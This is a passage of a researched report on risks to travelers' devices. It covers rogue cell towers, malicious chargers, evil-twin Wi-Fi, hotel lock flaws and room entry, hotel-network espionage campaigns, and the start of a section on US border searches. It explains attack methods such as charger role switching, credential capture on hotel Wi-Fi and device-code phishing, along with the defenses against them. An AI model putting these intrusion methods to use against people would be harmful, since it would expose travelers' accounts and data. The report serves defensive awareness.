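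The team then built an adjustable tower and tried it on seven detectors, including Rayhunter and the method of Tucker and colleagues. Each missed some attacks. Rayhunter had detected every attack in an earlier EFF test against a commercial device, so detection depends heavily on how the operator sets up the tower. Oh and colleagues retrained one detector to be more sensitive to the case it handled worst, but it then raised false alarms on up to 15% of ordinary traffic.

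### Fake towers that send text messages

Police have had more success against criminals, who must contact many strangers to make money. In October and November 2025, a Malaysian man drove around Singapore for up to 12 hours a day with a rogue tower in his car. According to AsiaOne's *'SMS blaster' in car sent over 10,500 phishing messages* (2026), the texts it sent led to a fake web page that collected WhatsApp login details. Singapore jailed him in September 2026.

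A month earlier, Malaysian authorities had arrested a 65-year-old man on suspicion of carrying a similar device in his vehicle. AsiaOne's *Malaysian authorities stop SMS phishing scam targeting Singapore-JB travellers* (2026) reports that the scam targeted people crossing between Singapore and Johor Bahru. These texts can be convincing because they may appear in the same thread as the real sender's messages. *Inside SMS Spoofing* (Baluis, 2026) describes this happening in the Philippines, starting with a woman on vacation in Manila with her family.

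The tower only delivers the phishing text, so a traveler who never enters a password on a page reached from a text message should lose nothing. Some newer phones also let the owner turn off 2G, which blocks the usual route for these texts.

### Official warnings about chargers

On April 6, 2023, the FBI's Denver office advised people to avoid free charging stations in airports, hotels and shopping centers, saying that criminals had found ways to load malware onto phones through them. The office told CBS News that no specific incident had prompted the warning. According to EFF, the office had relied on an article that the FCC published in 2019. An FCC official then told the fact-checking site Snopes that the commission had seen no rise in complaints, Krebs on Security (2023) reported. The FCC now states that it knows of no confirmed case, according to a passage quoted in NTD's *Why You Should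 Think Twice Before Charging Your Phone at Airport Kiosks*.

The Transportation Security Administration, which screens US air passengers, still warned travelers in March 2025 not to plug phones directly into airport USB ports, according to Communications of the ACM's *Juice Jacking*. The authority that runs Washington's two main airports told AARP, the US organization for older people, that it had received no reports of malware in its USB ports.

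People might never suspect that a charger had stolen files from their phone, so a lack of complaints does not prove that such thefts don't happen. But fake cell towers and fake Wi-Fi networks are also hard to notice, and police have caught people using both.

### Experiments with malicious chargers

An attacker can compromise a phone through a charging port. In 2011 the company Aries Security built a charging kiosk to teach visitors to the Def Con hacker conference about the risk, and in 2013 researchers compromised iPhones through USB ports at another conference. Phone makers responded by adding a prompt that requires the owner's agreement before a computer at the other end of the cable can read the phone's files.

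In *ChoiceJacking*, Draschbacher, Maar and colleagues (2025) found that a charger could accept a phone's file-access prompt on the owner's behalf. Their Black Hat (2025) slides explain that the prompt relies on a rule that a USB port plays one role at a time, so a connected device should not be able to both request files as a computer and press buttons as a keyboard. The team, from Graz University of Technology, built a charger that switches roles. It starts as a keyboard and connects the phone to a second keyboard over Bluetooth. It then becomes a computer and requests the files, and the Bluetooth keyboard accepts. This last step takes a fraction of a second, according to heise online's *ChoiceJacking*.

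The researchers developed three techniques, one of which also worked on Apple devices. They reached private files on every phone they tested, which came from eight manufacturers. Most of the attacks required an unlocked screen, but on phones from two manufacturers they worked with the screen locked.

All but one of the manufacturers acknowledged the problem and began preparing fixes. Apple's came in iOS 18.4, which asks for a PIN or password, and Google's in Android 15, according to Tom's Guide's *New ChoiceJacking attack lets hackers steal data from your phone*. A fake keyboard that could press "accept" cannot get past this request without the PIN or password. Nadine, who charged her iPhone with a cable left in a conference hall, was safe from this attack if she had installed the update. Someone with an old Android phone that no longer gets updates may still be vulnerable.

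Criminals seem unlikely to find modified chargers worthwhile, though Commsrisk, a news site about telecommunications fraud, argues that they might in airport lounges and city cafés if the hardware is cheap. A criminal would have to install equipment in a public place, get the data out and then search strangers' photos for something to sell, while a fake cell tower in a car can reach thousands of phones in a few weeks.

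### False Wi-Fi at airports and on planes

A Wi-Fi network's name doesn't reliably identify who runs it. Phones store the names of networks they have used and may send out requests for them by name. In an "evil twin" attack, a small portable device detects such a request and immediately creates a network with the same name, which the phone then joins automatically.

Fifteen years ago, the operator of a fake network could read much of the traffic that passed through it. Most websites and apps now encrypt their traffic, and the browser checks a certificate to confirm it has reached the real site. The operator can usually still see which services a traveler uses and when, but cannot read the pages, passwords or session tokens. If the operator redirects the browser to an imitation of the employer's mail server, the browser normally shows a warning.

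Encryption does not help if a traveler types a password into an attacker's page, and people expect to see a login page before they get online on public Wi-Fi. Michael Clapsis, named in SecurityWeek's *Australian Man Sentenced to Prison for Wi-Fi Attacks at Airports*, exploited that expectation with a page that asked people to log in with an email or social media account. The page saved what they typed but never connected them to the internet.

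The investigation began in April 2024, after airline employees noticed a suspicious network during a domestic flight. According to the Australian Federal Police's *WA man jailed for stealing intimate material* (2025), officers searched Clapsis's hand luggage at Perth Airport and seized a portable wireless device, a laptop and a phone. They found evidence that the false pages had been used at airports in Perth, Melbourne and Adelaide and on domestic flights. They also found other people's login details and thousands of intimate images and videos. Clapsis had accessed several women's accounts to read their communications and steal intimate material.

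After the search, Clapsis deleted 1,752 items from online storage and tried to wipe the phone remotely. He also broke into his employer's laptop to access its confidential meetings with the police about the case. He pleaded guilty to 15 counts, and in November 2025 a Perth court sentenced him to seven years and four months in prison, with parole possible after five years. The judge said the offending spanned several years, according to Security Affairs' *Australian man jailed for 7+ years over airport and in-flight Wi-Fi attacks*.

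It is unclear how much of this came from the fake networks, because Clapsis also misused his IT access at a previous job, and the police do not say how many accounts he accessed with passwords people typed into the Wi-Fi page.

The police recommend a VPN, which encrypts everything between the device and a server elsewhere. That would hide a traveler's browsing from a fake network but would not have stopped this theft, because the victims typed their passwords before they were online. The police also advise avoiding any network that asks for an email or social media account, which would have prevented the theft. Even with the password, a thief could not have logged in to an account that also requires a physical security key, like the one on Nadine's key ring.

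### Which threat has harmed travelers most

The evidence of actual harm is strongest for false Wi-Fi, by a narrow margin. It comes mostly from one offender's case, but police recovered stolen login details and a court established what he had done. Rogue cell towers rank second. They have reached far more people, with over 10,500 messages sent from a single car, but the reports give the number of texts sent, not the number of accounts lost. A count of victims could easily move them into first place. Public chargers are a distant third, with no confirmed victim after more than a decade of demonstrations.

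The ranking is different for a traveler who interests an intelligence service. A foreign service could learn whom an executive meets by tracking the executive's phone around a city, which would earn a criminal nothing. A rogue tower is most useful to a service working outside its own country, since a government at home can often get the same information from the phone company. Doctored chargers are also plausible mainly as a state method, because they are better suited to targeting one chosen guest than a whole departure lounge. They would now need an out-of-date phone or a new flaw to work. Anyone with a portable device can set up a fake airport network, but a state may do better by using the hotel's own network or the internet provider behind it.

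## Evidence of entry into hotel rooms and safes

An intruder who gets into a hotel room can break into some laptops within seconds using a USB stick. Since 2012, researchers have published three ways of opening hotel locks, which together affected millions of doors. Burglars used one of them to rob dozens of rooms. Intelligence services also enter hotel rooms, according to press reports and security guides, though a service working in its own country can often ask the hotel for a key.

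### Three flawed locks

Each of these locks checks on its own whether a card may open the door. It must accept the guest's card, housekeepers' master cards and an emergency card that opens every door. Staff must also be able to program the locks.

In July 2012, the security researcher Cody Brocious showed that Onity locks did not check devices plugged into their programming socket. A homemade device costing about $50 could open a lock in a fraction of a second. Brocious (2012) estimated that there were ten million of these locks, in about a third of the world's hotels. *Hotel Lock Security Vulnerability is Reminder of Government's Ambiguous Role*, a commentary by the American Civil Liberties Union, gives a lower figure of more than four million rooms.

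The second discovery began with a theft in 2003, when someone took a laptop from a locked room in a Berlin hotel during a hacker conference. The hotel found no sign of force and no entry in the lock's records, so it dismissed the complaint. Two of the owner's friends, Tomi Tuominen and Timo Hirvonen, who later worked at F-Secure, investigated on and off for more than a decade. According to F-Secure's *Researchers Find Way to Create Master Keys to Hotels*, they learned to turn any card from a hotel, even one that had expired five years earlier, into a master key within minutes. The method worked on Vision, an older lock system that the Swedish company Assa Abloy sold under its VingCard brand. Their work shows that an intruder could enter a room without leaving a trace, but it does not establish how the Berlin thief got in. Hirvonen told Digital Trends that the owner's work at the time gave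 someone a motive for the theft.

Estimates of how many hotels used Vision in 2018 vary widely. Fortune (2018) reported 40,000 locations in 166 countries. Schneier's *Security Vulnerabilities in VingCard Electronic Locks* quotes an article that puts the researchers' estimate at 140,000 hotels. SBS's *Hotel key cards help hackers break in* reported that Assa Abloy believed only several hundred thousand rooms still had the system. Across 40,000 hotels, that would average fewer than 25 rooms each, so both hotel counts probably include properties that had already changed their locks.

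The third flaw is in Saflok locks, made by the Swiss company dormakaba. *Unsaflok* (Wouters, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker who has read any one card from a hotel can forge a pair of cards that opens every door there. A forged card can also retract the deadbolt. The flaw affected more than three million doors at 13,000 properties, including some apartment buildings, in 131 countries.

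### Repairing one door at a time

Onity's locks could not take a software update. Each needed a new circuit board, which cost at least $25 with labor, and at first Onity expected hotels to pay. According to Andy Greenberg's WIRED article, republished by Pocket, Onity then gave hotels free plastic plugs to cover the sockets, and in December 2012 it agreed to pay all or part of the cost of replacing locks at Marriott, Hyatt and InterContinental hotels. About five years after the disclosure, Greenberg built the device from the published instructions and tried it on one lock at each of four New York hotels. Three did not respond, including one at a hotel where Brocious's device had worked in 2012. The fourth, at a cheap chain, opened, so at least one hotel still had a vulnerable lock, but four locks are too few to estimate how many remained.

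F-Secure reported the flaw in April 2017, and Assa Abloy released a software update to fix its Vision locks about a year later. According to Axios' *World's most popular hotel door lock vulnerable to hackers* (2018), some doors probably still lacked the update.

Saflok hotels had more work to do because they had to update or replace every lock, reissue every card and upgrade the front desk's equipment. Some also had to change elevators, parking garages or payment systems. The first hotels began the work in November 2023, 14 months after the researchers reported the flaw. By March 2024 hotels had fixed about 36% of the locks, which left nearly two million doors unfixed.

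Some of the later repairs may not have worked. MTU Red Team's *Hotel Lock Hacking* (2026), notes from a talk at a student security group at Michigan Technological University, describes a cheap repair that did not really solve the problem and an expensive one that did. The group says many properties chose the cheap one because the marketing was confusing, but it gives no numbers. Researchers have also kept looking for flaws. Holland's *Hacking Hotel Locks; The Saflok Vulnerabilities Expanded*, a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2025, covered parts of the system that the first team had not discussed. dormakaba's page for affected customers, *System 6000™, Ambiance™, and Community™*, lists four further security notices from May 2025 to August 2026. A guest cannot tell by looking at a Saflok lock whether the hotel has repaired it.

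### What the lock records

A hotel that suspects an intruder can check the lock's log. Each entry in an Onity lock's log gives the time and a number that identifies the card or, for a master card, the employee who carries it. If an intruder used Brocious's device, the log would show that someone had opened the door with the hotel's programming equipment, which might make a manager suspicious.

But Brocious also found that an intruder could read enough from the lock to forge an employee's master card, and the log would then show that employee entering the room. His paper gives the example of a murder investigation in which an innocent employee becomes the prime suspect because of this record. According to Wouters and colleagues, a Saflok log entry may also identify the wrong card or employee.

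An unexplained entry is worth following up, but someone else may have come in even if the log shows only the housekeeper. The guest may not find out what the log shows, because the hotel keeps it and has no obvious reason to read it unless something is missing.

### Burglaries with the Onity device

In September 2012, two months after Brocious's talk, thieves robbed several rooms at a Hyatt in Houston. The management told one victim by letter that nobody had picked the lock or opened it with a key, according to a news report quoted by Skift (2012). SiliconANGLE (2012) reported that the hotel's records also showed no entry with a staff key. Police arrested Matthew Allen Cook, 27, and charged him with theft, but did not say how he had entered. White Lodging, the company running the hotel, blamed the lock flaw, Gizmodo reports. That explanation fits the records, but it also benefited White Lodging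 by clearing its own employees.

The evidence from Arizona is better, because police seized the burglar's devices and he later described how he used them. Aaron Cashatt saw a television report about Brocious's discovery, found the instructions online and built a device small enough to hide in a sunglasses case. Brocious's original had opened a door at only one of the three New York hotels where he and Greenberg tried it. Cashatt said his improved version opened about 98% of Onity locks. When hotels began fitting the plastic plugs, he learned to remove one in about 20 seconds.

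Police estimated in June 2013 that Cashatt had committed 78 hotel burglaries. He pleaded guilty to three, for which prosecutors had the strongest evidence, and received a nine-year sentence. He and his accomplices took laptops, phones, passports and whole suitcases. Cashatt once escaped through a second-story window when a guest came back early. Another time, a guest walked out of the bathroom while Cashatt and his partner were packing the guest's belongings, and the partner hugged him like an old friend. The man took them for acquaintances, and they left after a short chat.

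At first the hotels suspected their own staff, because the burglars left no fingerprints or damage. Police heard about the break-ins only because televisions and luggage had disappeared.

Greenberg found no public reports of burglaries committed with the Onity device beyond Cashatt's and a handful in Texas, and a risk manager at a hotel insurance firm had heard of none after the first year. F-Secure knew of no attacks on Vision locks, and neither the Unsaflok researchers nor dormakaba knew of any on Saflok locks. These sources would probably have heard about a wave of thefts, but not about someone carefully copying data from a guest's device.

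In 2011, before the Onity flaw became public, Brocious's startup licensed it for $20,000 to the Lockmasters Security Institute, which teaches police and soldiers to open locks without being noticed. In August 2012 the US Naval Special Warfare Command bought $42,500 worth of training from the institute. The ACLU thought the training was most likely a course on covert entry, but could not rule out one on safe deposit boxes. These purchases show demand for lock-opening skills, but they do not show that anyone used the Onity flaw to spy on a guest.

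### The Syrian official's laptop

The best-known account of spies reaching a laptop in a hotel room comes from a 2009 article by Erich Follath and Holger Stark in the German magazine Der Spiegel. The New Republic's *Uncovering Syria's Secret Nuclear Site* reproduces the passage. In late 2006, a senior Syrian official checked into a hotel in Kensington, London, while Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, was watching him. When he went out, he left his computer in the room, and Israeli agents installed a program on it that could secretly steal data. The drive held construction plans, letters and hundreds of photos connected with a suspected nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in September 2007.

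In an extract from a later book, published in Ynetnews' *The long road to Syria*, the official came to London at the end of July 2007, only weeks before the bombing. In this account, two men waited in the lobby until he left, opened his door with keys and found the laptop on the desk. The extract and the Der Spiegel article both describe the unattended laptop and the hidden program, but their dates differ by at least seven months.

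The New Yorker (2012) also wrote that Mossad had taken evidence of the reactor from a Syrian official's computer, but noted that nobody in Israel discussed the affair on the record and that reports usually credited foreign sources. Israel officially acknowledged the air strike in March 2018, according to *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, an entry in a legal reference work from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center. The entry still says only that the laptop operation "reportedly" happened. Other histories, such as Oleson's *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (2019), cite the Der Spiegel article, so the number of retellings makes the story look better confirmed than it is. The claim that Israel got material from an official's computer is fairly well supported, but the date and manner of entry are not.

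### The lock in Dubai

In January 2010 a team murdered Mahmoud al-Mabhouh, a senior Hamas official, in room 230 of the Al Bustan Rotana hotel in Dubai. Dubai's police chief said he was 99% certain they worked for Mossad. One suspect had taken a room on the same corridor that afternoon, and another posed as hotel staff. According to the police timeline in The National, the door's access panel showed a failed attempt to reprogram the lock at about 8 p.m., while al-Mabhouh was out.

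It is less clear how the killers eventually got in. The Washington Times (2010) reported that al-Mabhouh might have opened the door himself. An early news report mentioned copied keys, and Toool's *Assasination and hotel door security*, a post on a lock specialist's blog, noted that many electronic locks also have a mechanical keyhole. The ACLU wrote that the killers had apparently reprogrammed the lock, a stronger claim than the police timeline supports. The lock was a VingCard, but nothing links the attempt to the flaw F-Secure later found in Vision.

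The record is still good evidence that a professional team tampered with a hotel lock and that the attempt left a trace, which police looked for because they were investigating a murder.

### "Bag operations" and cooperative hotels

Both of these cases involve a service working outside its own country, but a host government can get into hotel rooms more easily. A travel security guide on Auburn University's website uses the term "bag operations" for secretly entering hotel rooms to steal or copy documents and data, and describes the practice as "routine procedure in quite a few countries". The host country's security service usually does it, often with help from hotel staff, though a competitor or the company the traveler is visiting may do it too. According to the guide, retired intelligence officers commonly take jobs in the security departments of large hotels, and some intruders come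 at night while the guest is asleep.

The guide resembles US government training material. It tells travelers to report thefts to the US embassy and uses an example from a "cleared" company (one approved for secret government work), but it names no author or agency. Parts of it must be old, since it covers magnetic media and calling cards for public telephones. Its most concrete evidence of hotel-room entry is reports of travelers who went back for a forgotten item and found strangers in the room who said they had come to repair the television. It gives no countries, dates or numbers for these reports, so it shows what security trainers believed and taught but not how often such entries happen.

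Hotel staff could plausibly help someone enter a guest's room because they make new keys all day. Police can ask the front desk for a key, as the ACLU explains. A US court order can also compel the hotel to open a room and forbid it to tell the guest. A hotel would be much less likely to help foreign agents, so lock flaws are most useful to burglars and to intelligence services operating abroad. A fully repaired lock does not protect a guest from a host government that has the hotel's cooperation, and the lock's log would show entry with an ordinary card.

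### Room safes and door chains

A hotel can open a room safe without the guest, just as it can open the door. It needs a way to do this because guests forget their codes, but anyone the hotel chooses to help can use the same method. The Auburn guide calls leaving sensitive information in a room safe an invitation to copy it, and describes the hotel's main vault as little better. For cash, however, it recommends the hotel's own safe or a deposit box. The owner will notice if cash goes missing, and the hotel may be liable, but an intruder can copy a laptop's data and put the laptop back without the owner noticing.

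A room safe does not protect against thieves who can carry it away, and Cashatt stole entire safes. A safe can still stop a curious cleaner or a hurried thief. It would have done little to protect Nadine's laptop from someone with the hotel's help during the nine hours the laptop was inside on Tuesday.

Brocious, F-Secure and the Unsaflok researchers all recommend a door chain or latch, because a card cannot release it. The guide adds that connecting doors often have neither. A chain works only while the guest is in the room, so it could not have protected the laptop Nadine left behind when she went to dinner on Wednesday. The guide advises carrying a laptop with sensitive information at all times or leaving it at home.

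## Malware investigations of hotel and conference networks

Guests who carry their laptops everywhere can still be attacked through the networks they connect to. Since 2014, security companies and the US and Dutch governments have described six operations in which spies used hotels, conference venues or internet providers to reach their targets, or traveled abroad to break into Wi-Fi networks. Investigators link four of them to Russian intelligence services. The evidence ranges from a few words of Korean in a program to a rental car with an antenna in the trunk.

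### DarkHotel's false updates

The Russian security company Kaspersky uses the name DarkHotel for a group that spied on executives through the networks of expensive hotels. According to Kaspersky's *The Darkhotel APT* (2014), the group hid code in the hotel's internet login page, where guests entered their last name and room number. For a few chosen guests, the code displayed an offer to update a familiar program such as Adobe Flash. The download contained the genuine installer with a backdoor attached, so the update probably seemed to work.

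The attackers used the backdoor to help identify the more important victims, then installed more tools on their computers. One recorded keystrokes and another collected passwords saved in the browser. A third could stay inactive for 180 days and then restore the group's access if someone had removed the other malware.

The attackers knew a target's full name, room number, and expected arrival and departure times. Kaspersky found that the attackers' access to hotel networks also gave them guests' check-in details. The login page could supply the name and room number, but the expected arrival time must have come from somewhere else, such as the reservation system. Kaspersky's researchers took decoy computers to the same hotels, but nobody attacked the machines. This is consistent with the attackers working from a list of names, but Kaspersky called the result inconclusive and said the exact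 method of targeting was unknown.

The targets included chief executives, sales directors and senior research staff, many of them visiting Asia on business. Kaspersky reports that the hotel attacks were most frequent from August 2010 through 2013, though some of the group's tools date from 2007. Kaspersky counted thousands of infections but did not say how many came from hotels. Most infections came from file-sharing networks, where the group had hidden its malware in Japanese comics. At the hotels, the attackers deleted their files when a target's stay ended, and Kaspersky found traces of only a couple of incidents on one hotel's network.

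Kaspersky did not name a government. It described the group as Korean-speaking because of text in the code, and one of the tools also shut itself down on computers set to Korean. Programmers can plant such clues, so they are weak evidence of who was responsible.

It is also unclear how the group got into the hotels' networks. In 2015 the security company Cylance found a flaw in a brand of internet gateway, the device that connects guests to the internet and shows the login page. The flaw let outsiders rewrite the gateway's files without a password. ITPro's *Public Wi-Fi hotspots in hotels and conference centres pose remote access risk* reported that 277 hotel, conference-center and data-center networks had it. The flaw would have allowed attacks like DarkHotel's, but that does not show the group used it.

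### Duqu 2.0 at the Iran nuclear talks

In 2015 Kaspersky discovered that someone had broken into its network with an advanced spying program, which it named Duqu 2.0. CIO's *The Duqu cyberespionage group compromised venues hosting Iran nuclear negotiations* reported that Kaspersky then scanned its customers' computers for the program and found it at hotels that had hosted talks between Iran and six world powers. Nextgov's *Spies Hacked Iran Nuclear Talk Hotels* (2015) reported that the attackers had infected three such hotels, all in Europe, before the talks began.

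The attackers may have been more interested in the hotels' equipment than in the guests' laptops. Duqu 2.0 had more than 100 modules, including one for compressing video. Global Voices' *Stuxnet-Like Digital Attack on Iran Nuclear Talks May Have Come from Israel* (2015) reports that Kaspersky's researchers thought the hotels' video and audio conference systems might have been targets, but could not say whether the attackers had targeted individual negotiators. If the target was the microphones in the meeting room, delegates could have been overheard even if they had brought no devices.

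The evidence against Israel is indirect. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Kaspersky Lab Says Cyberattack Targeted Iran Talks Venue* (2015) reported that Kaspersky and the US company Symantec both found code shared with an earlier program, Duqu, which security experts believe Israelis wrote. Israel's deputy foreign minister denied involvement.

### APT28 in European hotels

APT28 is a hacking group that Western governments identify as Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In July 2017 it emailed hotel employees a document that looked like a reservation form, according to the US security company FireEye. Opening it could install malware called GameFish. The hackers then moved through the hotel's network, looking for the machines that controlled guest and staff Wi-Fi.

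CyberScoop reported infections at seven or more hotels in Europe and one in the Middle East, while SecurityWeek reported infected hotels in seven European countries and one Middle Eastern country. FireEye attributed the infections to APT28 with moderate confidence, partly because the group had used GameFish before. According to Security Affairs, FireEye saw no theft of guests' passwords at these hotels, so the evidence shows preparation for spying on guests but not that any guest lost data.

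FireEye did know of a victim elsewhere. APT28 logged in to this person's computer with stolen credentials twelve hours after they joined a public Wi-Fi network, according to Technology Decisions' *APT28 malware targets hotel guests*. At the hotels, the group used a free tool called Responder, which exploits the way Windows laptops look for shared drives and printers. A laptop may send a request for a named printer to every machine on the local network. Responder replies as if it were the printer, and the laptop sends it the owner's username and a scrambled password without the owner clicking on anything. The attacker can then try to crack the password.

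### Russian hackers on the road

The GRU also sent hackers abroad. The most detailed account is *US v Morenets* (2018), an indictment of seven GRU officers in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania. Prosecutors allege that Unit 26165 usually worked from Russia and sent a team when remote hacking failed or the stolen accounts did not give access to the files it wanted. The traveling hackers were Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov, whose targets in 2016 were officials who had investigated doping by Russian athletes or called for those athletes to be banned.

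Morenets visited Rio de Janeiro in July 2016, before the Olympics, and was there again with Serebriakov from August 13 to 19. A colleague supporting them remotely researched a hotel chain where Olympic officials were staying and looked up ways to break into its Wi-Fi routers. On August 19 an anti-doping official of the International Olympic Committee logged in to the database that holds athletes' medical and drug-test records. The GRU captured the official's username and password and used them to access the records that the official could see.

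An official of the US Anti-Doping Agency lost more, but the link to hotel Wi-Fi is weaker. The official used Wi-Fi at a Rio hotel and other places, and on September 6 the hackers obtained the logins for the official's work VPN and mailbox, which held over 90,000 messages. The two hackers who had traveled to Rio had left more than two weeks earlier. They might have left a way back into the hotel's network, but the GRU was also sending phishing emails, and the indictment does not specify which method worked. The hackers then tried the official's logins on 33 of the agency's systems, but all the attempts failed.

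The Lausanne case is the clearest example of hackers using a hotel connection to reach an employer's network. In September 2016 an official from Canada's anti-doping body stayed at a conference hotel in Lausanne. Serebriakov took a room in the same hotel and Morenets stayed nearby. The indictment alleges that they broke into the hotel Wi-Fi on September 19, used it to get into the official's laptop, read the official's email and tried to install malware. The next day the official noticed a sent message that they had not written, which ended "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen", a botched imitation of the official's phone signature. By then the hackers had begun using the official's credentials to enter the office network in Canada, where they remained until the organization took it offline on or after October 24.

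In April 2018 Morenets and Serebriakov flew to the Netherlands with two support officers, Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin. This time they targeted the headquarters in The Hague of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which was investigating the poisoning in Britain of a former GRU officer. The four men rented a car, put Wi-Fi interception equipment in the trunk and parked outside with the antenna under a jacket. They could control the equipment from a laptop or over a mobile connection. Serebriakov's backpack held a WiFi Pineapple, a device costing about $100 that imitates Wi-Fi networks.

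Dutch intelligence officers had been watching the team, according to the BBC's *How the Dutch foiled Russian 'cyber-attack' on OPCW*. On April 13, after the Russians switched on the equipment, the officers stopped them. One of the Russians tried to destroy a phone. The Dutch put all four on a plane to Moscow that day and kept their equipment. It is not certain what gave them away. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018) cites a report in the newspaper NRC that a Russian embassy employee involved in the operation kept calling Moscow, and that someone may have intercepted the calls.

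The seized equipment linked the men to the earlier trips. It contained records of the two Lausanne hotels' Wi-Fi and a photo of Serebriakov at the Rio Olympics. Morenets was carrying a receipt for a taxi ride to a Moscow airport from the street behind his unit's headquarters. Russia said the men had come to test the security of its own diplomatic missions, which does not explain why their antenna pointed at the OPCW. No court has tested the US charges, but the equipment and receipt are much better evidence of who was responsible than similarities in code.

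### Interception by the internet provider

Spies in Moscow could work through internet providers, so they did not need to break into a building's Wi-Fi. Microsoft's *Frozen in transit* (2025) describes an operation that a group called Secret Blizzard had been running against foreign embassies since at least 2024. The US government identifies the group as part of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

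When a Windows laptop joins a network, it requests a small Microsoft page to check that it is online. Hotels intercept such requests to show their own login pages. Secret Blizzard intercepted them from inside the internet provider's network and used a false login page. That page led to what was probably a certificate error, which prompted the user to download a program disguised as a Kaspersky installer.

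The program installed false root certificates. A computer uses root certificates to determine which authorities to trust when it checks a website's identity, so the browser no longer warned the victim about imitation sites. Microsoft believes the group could then read most of the victim's browsing, including some passwords and session tokens. The program also created an administrator account with a password that never expires.

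Avoiding hotel Wi-Fi does not help, because the problem lies with Russian internet providers, which also serve local SIM cards, cafés and rented apartments. Microsoft suspects that the operation relied on SORM, the system Russian security services use to monitor communications. The company advises sending all traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a trusted network, or using a provider that the local government does not control, such as a satellite service.

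### Hotel gateways in 2026

In July 2026 the security company ReliaQuest reported that hackers had taken over internet gateways at hotels and conference centers in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia. These gateways tell guests' devices where to find websites. *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* (Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hackers made the gateways give out the addresses of the hackers' own servers instead, some of which displayed imitation Microsoft pages. The affected guests worked in finance, law, health care, energy and other industries.

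A week later Microsoft (2026) published its own findings on the campaign, which it calls CaptiveCrunch and dates to early May. Some guests saw fake browser or Windows updates, as DarkHotel's victims had. The malware could record keystrokes and audio, copy session tokens and search for chosen types of file, including source code and encryption keys. Microsoft also found that the hackers used AI for much of the work.

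Other guests received a code to enter on Microsoft's real sign-in page. Microsoft offers code logins for devices that cannot show an ordinary sign-in page. The hacker starts a login and gets a code, and a guest who enters it approves the hacker's session. Because the page is genuine, the browser shows no warning and a second login factor does not help. Nadine's security key would have completed the login for the hacker. An employer can prevent this by turning off code logins, as both companies recommend.

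The two companies reached different conclusions about who was responsible. Capraro and colleagues noted that APT28 had hijacked home and small-office routers in a similar way, but did not attribute the campaign to it. Microsoft attributes it to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. It cites similar techniques and victims, and can probably see more of the campaign because it runs the accounts under attack. Neither company had established how the hackers got into the gateways. Many of the affected networks had similar equipment and management systems, so Microsoft thinks the hackers may have broken into a service that many venues share.

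### What a VPN would have stopped

A VPN protects only the traffic that goes through it. A full tunnel carries all traffic, while a split tunnel carries only traffic to the employer and sends the rest outside the VPN, over the hotel's network. An always-on tunnel starts automatically and blocks other connections until it is running. The table is a judgment based on the published methods, and it omits the Hague case, where the target was an office network.

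| Operation | VPN started by the traveler | Always-on full tunnel | Refusing updates and installers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkHotel | No, the offer came first | Not if it lets the hotel's login page through | Yes |
| Duqu 2.0 | No | No | No |
| APT28 in hotels (2017) | Partly | Yes, if it also blocks other devices on the Wi-Fi | No |
| Rio and Lausanne (2016) | Partly | Probably, if it also blocks other devices on the Wi-Fi | Probably not |
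| Secret Blizzard | Only once it is running | Yes, if nothing gets out before it starts | Yes |
| CaptiveCrunch (2026) | Only once it is running | Mostly | Stops the malware but not the false logins |

Capraro and colleagues write that an always-on, full-tunnel VPN effectively stops the 2026 attack, but that a split-tunnel VPN may not. They add that switching to another DNS service, such as Google's, does not help by itself because the gateway can forge the replies. Hotels usually block VPNs until the guest has logged in, so a VPN does not protect the guest on the login page, where DarkHotel put its false updates. Mobile data avoids the problem unless the phone network is also under hostile control.

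Refusing updates while traveling is easy and would have stopped the malware in three of the six operations. Travelers can install updates before they leave, and Microsoft advises getting any others through the operating system's own update tool, never from a web page.

A VPN login is also worth stealing, as the US anti-doping official's case shows. The Olympic official's login to the athletes' database came from a Brazilian internet address, so it probably did not go through a VPN to an office abroad. A VPN would have hidden that login from anyone listening on the hotel Wi-Fi, but not from malware already on the computer.

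### Whose cases become public

Security companies mostly have data from their own customers. Kaspersky found Duqu 2.0 at the three hotels because they were its customers, and it knew what to look for only because the same attackers had broken into Kaspersky itself. Its search would have missed a hotel that used another company's software. Capraro and colleagues saw their clients' traffic but had little access to the gateways. Microsoft can best observe Windows and Microsoft accounts, which may be partly why the 2026 reports cover them at length and include little about phones or Macs.

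The publishers also choose what to release. Security companies gain customers from striking discoveries, though ReliaQuest's main advice in this case was to use a VPN, not its own product. Governments have other motives. In the Dutch Ministry of Defence's letter to parliament, *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), the defense minister called the disclosure unusual and said it would hamper further Russian operations.

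Investigators attributed none of the six operations to China or the United States, but that is weak evidence that those countries don't run such operations. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* describes leaked slides from 2010 about a US method for redirecting a target's Wi-Fi traffic to a server that infects the target's computer.

The reports therefore give a minimum number of operations but no rate of infection per trip. They also contain little about individual victims. The best-documented losses among travelers are those of the three anti-doping officials, and the public knows about them because the GRU published what it stole and the Dutch seized its hackers' equipment.

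## Border searches of devices in law, statistics and recovered software

A border officer can openly ask for a traveler's phone, while spies who attack travelers through hotel Wi-Fi have to hide what they are doing. In some countries, a traveler who refuses to unlock the phone commits a crime. The best evidence comes from the United States, which publishes its search rules and counts its searches. Some of the evidence from China comes from search apps that officials happened to leave on some phones and that researchers were able to examine.

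### From request to copy

*Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), a US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) directive that took effect on January 1, sets out the agency's current procedure. An officer asks for the device and may request the passcode. The officer or the traveler then disconnects the device from all networks, because officers may examine only what is stored on it, not data held solely in the cloud. In a basic search, which CBP allows without any suspicion, the officer looks through messages, photos and files by hand. The officer can still make a record of a basic search. At New York's JFK airport in 2019, an officer scrolled through Chinwendu Alisigwe's phone and photographed its contents, including other people's social security numbers, according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Alisigwe* (2026).

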